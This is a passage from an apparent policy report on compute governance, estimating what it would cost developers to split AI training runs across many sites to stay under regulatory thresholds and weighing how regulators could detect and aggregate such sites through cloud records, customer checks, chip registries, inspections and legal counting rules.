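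Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. Above 10 gigawatts in total, it expects networks whose individual sites draw between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. If that is right, companies will split their largest runs to get enough power rather than to avoid regulation, and the part at each site will still exceed any proposed site threshold.

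### A model of very small sites

At the other extreme, Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, calculates what a developer could do if every site had to stay below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. His May 2026 paper assumes ordinary internet connections of 100 Mbit/s, which are far too slow for synchronising at every step. Epoch AI estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 that way would take 5,000 years over typical home connections of 60 Mbit/s. The developer would therefore have to use low-communication training, and what it could achieve depends on how much compute that method wastes.

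Rahman's basic equation is:

effective compute = raw compute × efficiency

Raw compute is the number of operations that the chips actually spend on training. Effective compute is the amount that a single cluster would need to get the same result with a model of the same size. Efficiency is a number between 0 and 1, which he obtains by multiplying separate factors for each source of loss:

- For rare synchronisation, Rahman uses the factor 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of inner steps and α shrinks as models grow. For a model of 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 inner steps give a factor of about 0.91.
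- Compressing the updates costs about 1%.
- Combining many replicas is less efficient than training one. This factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and causes most of the loss in most of his examples.
- If the model itself is split between sites, compressing the intermediate results that pass between them causes a further loss.

If each site holds a whole replica and the first, second and third factors are 0.91, 0.99 and 0.40, the efficiency is about 0.36. A developer then needs nearly three times the raw compute of an ordinary run.

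Rahman also adjusts for the small memory of each site. If a site can hold only a small model, the developer has to use a large compute budget to train that model on an enormous amount of text. Beyond a certain point this is wasteful, because a larger model trained on less text would reach the same quality with fewer operations. Rahman therefore converts the result into the amount of well-planned, ordinary training that would produce an equally good model. The table shows his results. Its last column, calculated for this report, applies his hardware prices, 40% utilisation and a two-year period to a run at a single site.

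| Effective compute of the split run | Rule with a threshold at that level | Hardware for the split run | Ordinary training that gives an equally good model | Hardware for that ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty (ban) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About $1.3 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | About $6 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | About $21 million |

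(The first split run slightly overshoots its target, which is why the equivalent is above 10^24.)

The cost of splitting a run rises steeply with its size. In the first row, the developer pays about a fifth more than it would to train an equally good model in one place. In the second it pays about five times as much, and in the third about 180 times as much. The third row costs more than 120 times as much as the second but gives only about three times as much useful training.

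The replicas and overtraining account for some of the increase, but the slow links also seem to matter a great deal for the largest run. At 40% utilisation, the hardware in the third row could perform about 15 times more effective compute in two years than Rahman calculates, so the chips presumably spend most of their time waiting for data. His results for 10^25 FLOP are also sensitive to connection speed, with the hardware costing $13 million with links of 1 Gbit/s and $2.8 billion with links of 10 Mbit/s.

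Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed run threshold with hardware below every proposed site threshold, and that the models could be as capable as current frontier models. Under its assumptions, his calculation supports the first claim but not the second. The best model in the table is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training. That is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about a twenty-fourth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Training methods have improved since GPT-4, so the same compute now produces a better model, but developers at the frontier benefit from the same improvements.

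He argues that the quality adjustment is too harsh in mild cases, since a smaller model is cheaper to run and developers often overtrain on purpose. That argument has some force for the run at 10^25 FLOP, which uses seven times the ideal ratio of text to parameters. The run at 10^26 FLOP uses 51 times the ideal ratio, which is hard to justify as a way to cut the cost of running the model.

### Data and time

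Rahman names some assumptions that favour the evader, including that there is enough good text to train on without repeating any. He says that his largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, but his own figures imply about 235 trillion. At an efficiency of 0.39, an effective 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.5 × 10^26 raw operations, and a model of 180 billion parameters uses six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth trained on somewhat more than 30 trillion tokens. A developer would have to reuse its data many times or generate a great deal of it, so the third row of the table is probably too favourable to evasion, even before considering the other uncertainties.

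The assumption about time is more interesting, because it depends on the rule itself. A developer shouldn't train for so long that a competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, overtakes it. Rahman takes the maximum sensible length of a run from a formula by Epoch AI:

maximum length in years = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_software + g_investment)

Each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. At recent rates, hardware becomes 1.37 times more cost-effective per year, training methods 3 times more efficient, and spending on the largest runs 3.5 times higher. These rates give about four and a half months. For a treaty that held AI development back, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3% in the same three quantities, which gives 740 days. Such a treaty would therefore make long runs worthwhile, as well as making small sites necessary.

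But an estimate of what it would cost to evade the EU's threshold today, without a treaty, should use the shorter period. The developer would then need at least 5.4 times as much hardware, which would raise the cost from $31 million to more than $160 million, and the extra sites would lower the efficiency further.

Rahman writes that his configurations would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months, but that can't be right for the runs at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Their figures match 40% utilisation for the full 740 days, and in six months the same hardware would reach only about a quarter of each total. A developer could reach the totals in six months by buying more hardware, but that would cost more than the table shows. The prices also cover only hardware, not electricity, premises or staff for the many separate sites.

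### Beyond the measured range

The least certain part of the model is the penalty for replicas. Rahman fitted his efficiency factors to experiments on models of at most 16 billion parameters, with at most 16 replicas, but applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times more replicas. He acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the exact values above 10^26 FLOP, although he considers the overall finding robust. Estimates for runs that split the model between sites are especially sensitive to his assumptions. With cautious values for the loss from compressing intermediate results, a network of 2,000 sites would produce about half as much useful training as in his main estimate.

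He treats Covenant-72B as a successful test of the model, and its results led him to raise the compression factor he assumes from 16 to 150. But Covenant-72B had about 17 participants per round and no matched run in one place for comparison, so it gives little evidence of how much efficiency a run with hundreds of replicas would lose.

Two later papers measured the penalty with many more replicas, though on small models. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 replicas, and they believe earlier work had stopped at around 16 to 20. They divided a fixed amount of training among the replicas. With plain DiLoCo and 128 replicas, a model of 178 million parameters ended with a loss 16.5% higher than with ordinary training. When the replicas' updates are averaged, a few directions of change tend to dominate. The paper's method,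 IsoLoCo, combines the updates so that all directions have equal strength, which reduced the increase to 9.7%.

Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, kept the standard way of combining updates but changed the optimiser that each replica uses when it trains alone. They trained models of 512 million parameters with up to 96 replicas. Compared with ordinary training using the same optimiser, the loss was 12% higher with AdamW and 2.1% higher with SPlus.

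Noise is part of the explanation. When a fixed batch is divided among more replicas, each works from less data and gets a noisier gradient. Ordinary training averages the gradients before applying the optimiser. In DiLoCo, each replica applies the optimiser to its own noisy gradient, and averaging afterwards doesn't undo the distortion. In SPlus, the noise is roughly equal in all directions, so no single direction accumulates a large error.

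An extra experiment supports this account. With 64 replicas of a smaller model trained with AdamW, the loss was 9.6% higher than in ordinary training when the replicas combined their results after every step, and 11.4% higher when they did so every 30 steps. Most of the penalty therefore came from the number of replicas, so a developer could not remove it just by synchronising the finished updates more often.

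These percentages can be roughly converted into compute using Charles and colleagues' formula for how loss falls with model size. The conversion is this report's own calculation, and the formula comes from different models and data than the percentages do.

| Experiment | Replicas | Method | Increase in loss | Compute needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horoi and colleagues, 178 million parameters | 128 | DiLoCo | 16.5% | About 22 times |
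| Same | 128 | IsoLoCo | 9.7% | About 6.5 times |
| Belilovsky and colleagues, 512 million parameters | 96 | DiLoCo with AdamW | 12% | About 10 times |
| Same | 96 | DiLoCo with SPlus | 2.1% | About 1.5 times |

The last row slightly understates the gap, because SPlus did worse than another optimiser, SOAP, in ordinary training. A developer choosing the best method for each situation would compare SPlus on 96 replicas with SOAP in one place, which gives a gap of 3.9%, or about 2.2 times the compute.

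Epoch AI's naive trend predicts a factor of about 2.4 for 96 replicas, which is close to the best result but far too low for AdamW. Rahman estimates that training a much larger model across about a hundred sites would take nearly four times the compute of an ordinary run. The penalty tends to shrink as models grow, and the best optimiser already achieves a lower penalty than this on a small model, so his estimate for networks of that size may understate what an evader could achieve. Nobody has tested training across thousands of sites, so there is little basis for extending this conclusion to them.

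Better optimisers can't eliminate the cost of splitting a run, because each site would still have little memory. With no efficiency loss, the hardware for Rahman's run at 10^25 FLOP would cost about $11 million instead of $31 million, but the model would still be overtrained. Even so, a change of optimiser can alter the cost several-fold within months, which makes these prices a poor basis for a threshold meant to last for years.

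### The price of staying below a high or a low threshold

The same kind of estimate works for the executive order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s per site. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 145,000 H100s, which would cost about $7.3 billion at Rahman's prices. The developer can stay below the threshold by dividing the chips between two sites. If the sites are 1,000 km apart and the developer has to bury its own cable, the cable would cost about $60 million based on Epoch AI's figures, or less than 1% of the cost of the hardware. The sites can synchronise at every step, so the model is as good as it would have been at one site. With two replicas and low-communication training, the developer might not need the cable.

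Under the threshold of 16 H100s, the same run would need about 9,000 sites before any losses. Rahman's most expensive network costs $3.8 billion, takes two years and delivers the equivalent of only a twenty-fourth as much training. Splitting a frontier run therefore costs little extra under a threshold as high as the executive order's, but vastly more under a very low one, perhaps more than any company would pay.

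That protection is weakest for the smallest prohibited runs. At 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, a developer needs only a few sites, loses little efficiency and spends about $1.6 million. Even the strictest site threshold proposed so far would not make a run of that size expensive, so stopping one would require someone to find the sites and recognise that they work together.

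## Evidence on whether regulators could connect the sites

A regulator has to learn which sites are taking part in a split training run from the organiser or from someone else who can see part of the arrangement, such as the owner of the buildings, a cloud company or an employee. Researchers have mostly studied what these people could report, and have rarely tested whether a regulator would notice a hidden run. The evidence is therefore largely argument, expert ratings and estimates of who owns the chips.

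### Who knows that sites work together

Links between large sites are the easiest for regulators to trace. The company that runs the fibre knows which sites it connects, and Microsoft and Google have said publicly that they link data centres. If the developer rents the machines, as OpenAI does from Microsoft, the cloud company also knows which customer is using them. A regulator with the power to demand this information would need to ask only one or two companies.

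When data centres are loosely connected, whether regulators could link them depends on how many cloud companies are involved. A single company can see from its bills that one customer rents machines at several sites. If the sites belong to different companies, each sees only its part, and only the customer knows the total. Using several suppliers isn't suspicious in itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

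Cloud companies also rent from one another. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft gets some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again. The company that operates the building may then know only that Microsoft is its customer.

When many small sites train a model together, usually only the organiser has a full list of them. Pluralis, for example, assigned every machine in its network to a part of the model. Some projects want to do without an organiser, so that machines can join without approval and coordinate among themselves. Kryś and colleagues warn that it would be unclear who was accountable for such a network. So far, though, the groups behind the largest training runs over the internet have recruited openly and published their results.

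### Compute structuring and bank deposits

Compute structuring is the deliberate version of this problem. The name comes from banking. American banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers got around this rule by spreading their money over several accounts or days. Congress later made this splitting a crime in itself.

The history of the bank reporting rule in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggests that a reporting duty achieves little until it is enforced. Regulators did not enforce the rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion by customers.

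Unlike split bank deposits, replicas in a shared training run have to keep exchanging data, and regulators could look for that traffic. There are also far fewer customers to watch. Egan and Heim point out that an order large enough to matter usually involves negotiations with a sales team, so the cloud company already knows who is buying. But compute is harder to count than dollars, because a cloud company has to convert hours on different chips into operations. It also often can't tell whether the customer was training a model or running one.

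### What cloud companies could detect

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find such runs in cloud companies' records. Their method rests on these assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run.
- Each records how much computing a job does, how fast, and how much data it sends, without looking at the customer's code.
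- Each verifies who its customers are.
- The companies report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a slower run would fall behind the frontier.

The check then works as follows:

1. Compare each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two as possible training.
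2. Collect all such jobs that belong to one customer.
3. Add up the jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. Send inspectors if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough for a frontier run within three or four years.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for single jobs, so that the parts of a larger run still exceed it. The limit on computing speed would also be low, because a run of 10^26 operations over three to four years needs only about 800 to 1,100 H100s at peak speed, roughly a hundredth of the executive order's site threshold.

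Seferis and Fist reason through scenarios to test whether regulators could connect the sites, without an experiment or data from a cloud company. One of their better arguments is that disguising a job can add activity but can't reduce the computing that training requires. They also point out that each part of a split frontier run would still be a very large job.

The low thresholds would produce many false alarms. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which at peak speed could perform 10^24 operations in ten minutes and 10^26 in 16 hours. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to serving users. The check adds up consecutive jobs whether or not they are related, so it would flag any customer of that size almost permanently. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because so few companies operate at this scale. The check would produce a useful list of companies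 to question, but little evidence that particular sites had shared a run.

The better evidence for connecting sites is the data passing between them. Seferis and Fist argue that even if a method cut this traffic a thousandfold, a frontier run would still send a noticeable amount. Covenant-72B allows a rough check. Its participants sent about 4,400 times less data than they would have with full 32-bit updates at every step, yet each still had to download about 2.7 terabytes a day, which a cloud company could easily measure. It is harder to say whether this traffic would stand out, because Seferis and Fist give no figures for how much data ordinary AI customers move.

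The method's proponents admit that it would fail if sites could train with almost no exchange of data. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can be trained this way.

They also expect the exchanges to form a regular, recognisable pattern. Kryś and colleagues are less confident, because low-communication training lets sites vary when they synchronise. Research on recognising training from usage data doesn't settle the question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but the users were cooperative. Researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers on users who try to mislead them, and accuracy falls when a run spans several cloud companies.

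### Customer checks and shared records

Kryś and colleagues conclude that detecting a run split between cloud companies will be difficult unless the companies share information, and that work on customer checks is moving too slowly. The proposal they draw on is Egan and Heim's, from October 2023. It would require cloud companies to do the following for any customer above a threshold set in total operations:

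- Verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who own at least a quarter of it or exercise substantial control.
- Ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, who else will use it.
- Keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government.
- Share information with other cloud companies to find customers who spread their orders.

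The beneficial-owner check can connect accounts under different company names. Asking who else will use the machines helps when one cloud company rents from another. Under the scheme, cloud companies could also issue warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. But if three cloud companies each supplied a third of a run that just reached the threshold, none would issue even the first warning unless they compared records.

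Comparing records raises a legal problem, because American antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance, and note that it has already said companies may share information about cybersecurity threats. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the rest.

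Customer checks do not cover a company that trains on its own chips, as Google does. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme could later cover such companies, though this would probably require new legal authority.

Their full scheme has not become law, as far as the public record shows. The closest measure is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the rule would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. It would not cover an American developer that split a run between cloud companies.

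AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule implements a 2021 order on cyber threats and parts of Executive Order 14110. The identity checks are based on the 2021 order, but the reports on AI training are based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

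The Commerce Department may have made customer checks a condition of export licences for advanced chips by January 2026. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* makes this claim, but it is a vendor's blog post and therefore weak evidence.

### How many owners a regulator would have to watch

In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported a more relaxed view from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They said only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even when each company's sites were counted together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud companies about their large customers. Each site would still be too big to hide, and the fibre between sites would require visible construction.

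Figures from 2026 mostly support the claim about ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share grew while multi-site training was spreading. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and that Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

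These are estimates from public information. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' figures. A regulator that could see Nvidia's sales records would know considerably more. The estimates also leave out where the chips are, so a regulator could not use them to identify sites even if they listed every owner correctly.

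The five largest owners and the Chinese companies hold most of the world's AI chips, but many chips remain outside their control. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, that total was about 20 million. Subtracting the chips held by the five largest owners and the Chinese companies leaves nearly 5 million, some of which belong to well-known companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX. A training run the size of Grok 4 needs about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 3% of that remainder. Few of the remaining owners could supply that many alone, but several together could.

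The concentration of chip ownership hardly helps regulators find smaller runs. Rahman's network for a two-year run of 10^25 operations has 544 chips, fewer than one in 30,000 of the world's total. A regulator could watch every large owner closely and never find these chips.

Some chips are also missing from official records. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, a co-author of the detection proposal, that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, but that many chips would have computing capacity comparable to the executive order's threshold for a whole site.

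Later evidence gives less support to the argument about construction. Google's run across four regions needed no new fibre, and Microsoft built part of its network from fibre it already owned. Transformer itself warned that reinforcement learning could weaken the argument, because it might need neither very large sites nor new cables. Two months later, volunteers' machines did about four fifths of the computing for INTELLECT-2.

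Heim and Pilz's argument therefore still holds for frontier pretraining, where the sites are huge and there are few possible owners, but it was never strong for thresholds as low as 10^24 or 10^25 operations.

### Registries, whistleblowers and inspections

For small sites, Rahman considers methods that don't depend on cloud companies. He rates how well each would work against companies and other private groups, how well it would work against states, and how much it would burden everyone else.

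| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
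| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements. He gives reasons for them, but no measured detection rates, and he doesn't define what separates "medium" from "high".

**Chip registry.** Owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Rahman thinks this would work especially well against split runs, because they waste computing power and so need more chips. A location check would add evidence of where each chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit:

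maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server after 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away. Using several servers can narrow down its location, but every 0.1 milliseconds of ordinary network delay adds 15 km to the maximum distance. The method is therefore good at showing that a chip has left a country, but poor at finding the building it is in. Rahman expects that inspectors could use it to find individual sites, which seems optimistic unless owners also have to declare an address. If chips stopped replying, a regulator would at least know that something was wrong.

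**Whistleblowers.** A training run across hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. His argument is weaker for smaller networks. The 10^24-operation run he describes needs only two sites, and so hardly more staff than an ordinary small cluster.

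The United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, it would take almost two years to visit the 34 sites in Rahman's run at 10^25 operations, and about 260 years to visit the 4,706 sites in his largest run. Inspections are therefore more useful for following up a lead than for searching for sites. Rahman argues that evidence from one site can expose the others, and he recommends visiting suspected sites at the same time because a run can continue without a few of its sites.

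The memory limit would force a developer to use more sites, about five times as many to train a model of the same quality by Rahman's estimate. That would give whistleblowers and inspectors more to find, though the limit wouldn't reveal that the sites are connected.

Rahman expects bandwidth limits to hinder private groups, but rejects them because they would slow the internet for everyone. Traffic monitoring fails because each site in his run at 10^25 operations needs less than 40 Mbit/s, which is below what the average American household connection can upload or download, and because encryption hides the content.

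This appears to contradict Seferis and Fist, who expect traffic to reveal a split run, but they assume the observer is a cloud company that is looking at jobs on AI chips and knows which customer is running them. An internet provider sees one unremarkable connection among millions. The same data is much better evidence for someone who already knows the customer's name.

Rahman also recommends auditing large purchases, though he doesn't rate this measure in his table. He thinks spending on the scale of his larger networks would be easy to detect in a market economy. The smuggling estimates are a reason for some caution about that claim, since buyers moved many thousands of chips despite export controls.

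### What exists today

The table combines the readiness ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* with the legal position. "Near-term" means the tool needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Tool | What it can tell a regulator | Readiness | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | What one customer used at one cloud company | In use | A duty to report, and a way to combine companies' records |
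| Customer identity checks | Whether several accounts have the same owner | Near-term | A final rule that includes domestic customers |
| Electricity monitoring | That a large site exists | Usable for rough detection | A reliable way to tell training from other computing |
| Short-notice inspections | What is at one site | Usable | A legal right to enter |
| Whistleblower rewards | That a hidden run exists, and who takes part | No new technology needed | A law that covers training runs |
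| Chip registry | Who has which chips | Near-term | A duty to register |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | Suitable firmware, and a duty to use it |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research | New chips |

Whistleblower rewards may be the measure closest to becoming law. Rahman reports that the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations of chip export rules. The act would not cover unreported training runs, so rewards for exposing those would need another law.

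*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s already contain secure hardware that could support location checks, but Rahman stresses that the checks don't exist on current chips and that owners can't add them later unless certain firmware is already in place. On either account, a regulator would have to do without them for many of the chips now in use.

Tamper-proof meters that count a chip's operations are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Nvidia's H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed those counters to help engineers find faults, and an owner could tamper with them to mislead a regulator. Even a tamper-proof meter would only give a reliable total for one chip, so the regulator would still need to know which other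 chips had worked on the same model.

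## Rules for adding sites together

Even when a regulator knows every site in a split run, it needs a legal reason to add their capacities together and compare the total with one threshold. A rule could add up:

- (a) all the buildings on one campus (the campus rule)
- (b) all the sites joined by a fast link (the link rule)
- (c) everything one company owns or operates (the owner rule)
- (d) everything one developer uses, whoever owns it (the developer rule)
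- (e) all the hardware that works on one training run (the run rule)

To compare the rules, suppose the threshold is 10^20 FLOP/s, as in Executive Order 14110, and someone trains a model at 15 sites in different cities. Each site has a capacity of 0.97 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 97,000 H100s, so none has to register on its own. Together they have 14.55 × 10^20 FLOP/s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation they could perform 5 × 10^27 operations, about ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. One company might own all 15 sites, a developer might rent three from each of five cloud companies, or 15 independent parties might contribute one each.

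### Counting by place or by link

The campus rule is the easiest to check, because an inspector needs only a map and a count of the chips. It stops a company from putting 60,000 chips in each of two neighbouring buildings and calling them separate data centres. But drafters would have to decide how far apart two buildings can be and still count as one site, and a developer could then buy land and build just beyond that distance.

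Under the campus rule, the operator of the campus would have to report. If three unrelated tenants each keep 40,000 H100s there, their combined total exceeds the threshold, although they may never work together. The operator may also know how much electricity the tenants use but not how many chips they have. In the 15-site example, the campus rule has no effect, whoever owns the hardware.

Commerce's 2024 proposal was a link rule, if its wording extends to fibre between data centres. How the 15 sites synchronise determines whether such a rule covers them. At the usual ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of this size would suit a model of about 6.5 trillion parameters. With 10-second steps, synchronising at every step would require about 19,000 Gbit/s at each site, far above the proposal's limit of 300 Gbit/s. Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit updates and 100 inner steps would require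 roughly 50 to 135 Gbit/s at each site, which is below the limit.

That is more than ordinary links between data centres provide, but under the limit. The executive order had used a limit of 100 Gbit/s, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, so the choice of limit could determine whether the sites are counted together. It is also unclear who would report a cluster whose parts belong to five cloud companies.

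The link rule can also include too many sites. Under the proposal's transitive test, a single cable can add a whole group of sites to a cluster. On a broad reading, all the new sites and older supercomputers on Microsoft's AI WAN could count as one cluster even when they are doing unrelated work.

### Counting by company

The owner rule applies to chips that a company already has, so the company can report them before it decides what to train. If one company owns the 15 sites, it reports 14.55 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If a developer rents them from the five cloud companies, each cloud company reports 2.91 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Those five reports are accurate, but they don't show that the sites have the same customer. If 15 independent parties own one site each, none of them reports.

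That last gap matters less at a high threshold. At Rahman's prices, the hardware at each site would cost about $4.9 billion, and an organisation that can afford one such site probably owns enough chips elsewhere to exceed the threshold anyway. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, however, 15 parties could each buy 15 chips for about $750,000.

A company might also create subsidiaries and give each one a few sites. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan consider a developer that similarly divides its research spending among several companies. They point out that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can look past a company's separate legal status to its owners, labour law can treat several firms as one employer, and banking rules can group companies under common control. Ball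 and Ramakrishnan think these methods would work especially well in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that an artificial split would be obvious. Their argument is persuasive for the largest developers, but much less so for a small network whose members are unknown.

The owner rule's main disadvantage is that it covers a lot of hardware that isn't used for training. A cloud company that owns 200,000 H100s and rents them to thousands of small customers would have to report them all. This burden would be modest if the company only had to file a quarterly form, but serious if registration led to inspections or required a licence. Some hardware would also be reported twice if one company owns the chips and another operates the building, so a regulator could not simply add up the reports.

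The developer rule also covers rented hardware. A developer that rents the 15 sites reports the full 14.55 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the five cloud companies can confirm their shares. But rented capacity changes from week to week. A developer that rented 200,000 H100s for three weeks could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations and return the machines before the end of the quarter. The rule should count the highest capacity during the quarter, not the capacity on its last day. It could also count capacity under signed contracts for the next six months.

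When independent parties contribute the sites, whether the sites are added together depends on whether anyone counts as the developer. Prime Intellect and Pluralis clearly would have counted in their own runs. Commerce's proposal in the Federal Register defined a company broadly enough to include any "organized group of persons", so a volunteer project might have qualified too. A network with no central organiser would be harder to fit into either category.

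Like the owner rule, the developer rule counts machines that answer users' queries. Exempting them would be risky, because from outside they look much the same as machines that generate answers for reinforcement learning. It would be better to count all machines and ask developers to report how much computing they use for each purpose, though that breakdown would be hard to verify.

### Counting by run

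The run rule comes closest to measuring how much computing power is going into one model, which is what a regulator wants to know. It gives the same total for the 15 sites whether one company owns them, a developer rents them or independent parties contribute them. It also leaves out hardware that only serves users. The draft treaty already contains a version of this rule in its test for chips that perform workloads together.

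The run rule is difficult to apply because a data centre lasts for years, while a large training run may last a few months. The 15 sites might train 15 separate models in January, start training one model together in February, and all be serving users by summer. Under the run rule, they form a reportable cluster only while they are training the shared model. The regulator cannot add the sites together before that run begins, and once it has begun, the regulator must learn of it from the organiser or someone else who knows.

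Honest developers could report training runs before they start. Commerce's proposal required notice of runs planned within six months, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance and that outsiders can check it. But developers often change their plans, whereas an inspector can count chips and read rental contracts before a run begins. The owner and developer rules therefore suit a register better, even though they describe the run less accurately.

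The organiser is best placed to report, since a contributor may know only about its own machine. The law would also have to deal with sites that join and leave during a run. In a run like Pluralis's, where most contributors came and went, adding up every machine that took part would greatly overstate the network's capacity. The highest capacity in use at any one time is the better measure.

Drafters would also have to decide what belongs to a run. Ball and Ramakrishnan list disputed cases, such as computing used to generate synthetic training data, work lost when a run fails and restarts, and learning that continues after a model's release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that narrow definitions invite abuse. If developers could leave out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a run, they could hide a substantial part of their work. Under the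 run rule, this choice also determines which sites count. If generating training data isn't part of the run, a developer can move that work to other sites and report only the rest.

The run rule also could not replace a threshold for total training compute, because a single site too small to require registration can still perform a run of 10^26 operations.

### The 15 sites under each rule

The table shows what a regulator would receive if everyone complied. Totals are in units of 10^20 FLOP/s. The last column shows what would happen if one company owned the sites and used them only to serve users.

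| Rule | One company owns all 15 | One developer rents from five cloud companies | 15 independent parties contribute | One company owns all 15, but only serves users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Campus | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| (b) Link over 300 Gbit/s | One report of 14.55 if the links are fast enough; otherwise none | As on the left, but unclear who reports | As on the left, but unclear who reports | One report of 14.55 if the links are fast enough; otherwise none |
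| (c) Owner | One report of 14.55 | Five reports of 2.91 | No report | One report of 14.55 |
| (d) Developer | One report of 14.55 | One report of 14.55 | One report of 14.55 if someone directs the run; otherwise none | One report of 14.55 |
| (e) Run | One report of 14.55, once there is a run | One report of 14.55, once there is a run | One report of 14.55, if the organiser or the parties report the run | No report |

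If the five cloud companies own other data centres, they would report more than 2.91 under the owner rule, and the developer's share would be even harder to pick out.

### How small a site should count

A rule that adds sites together could in principle include every office with a few AI chips. A minimum site size would spare the owners of small sites the paperwork, but a developer could then evade the rule by keeping each site below the minimum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that needs 100,000 H100s and spreads them over 20 data centres of 5,000 each. If developers can pool clusters of that size, inspectors have to monitor those clusters too.

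One way to choose the minimum is to decide how many sites would make splitting a run impractical:

minimum size = capacity needed for the run ÷ number of sites at which splitting becomes impractical

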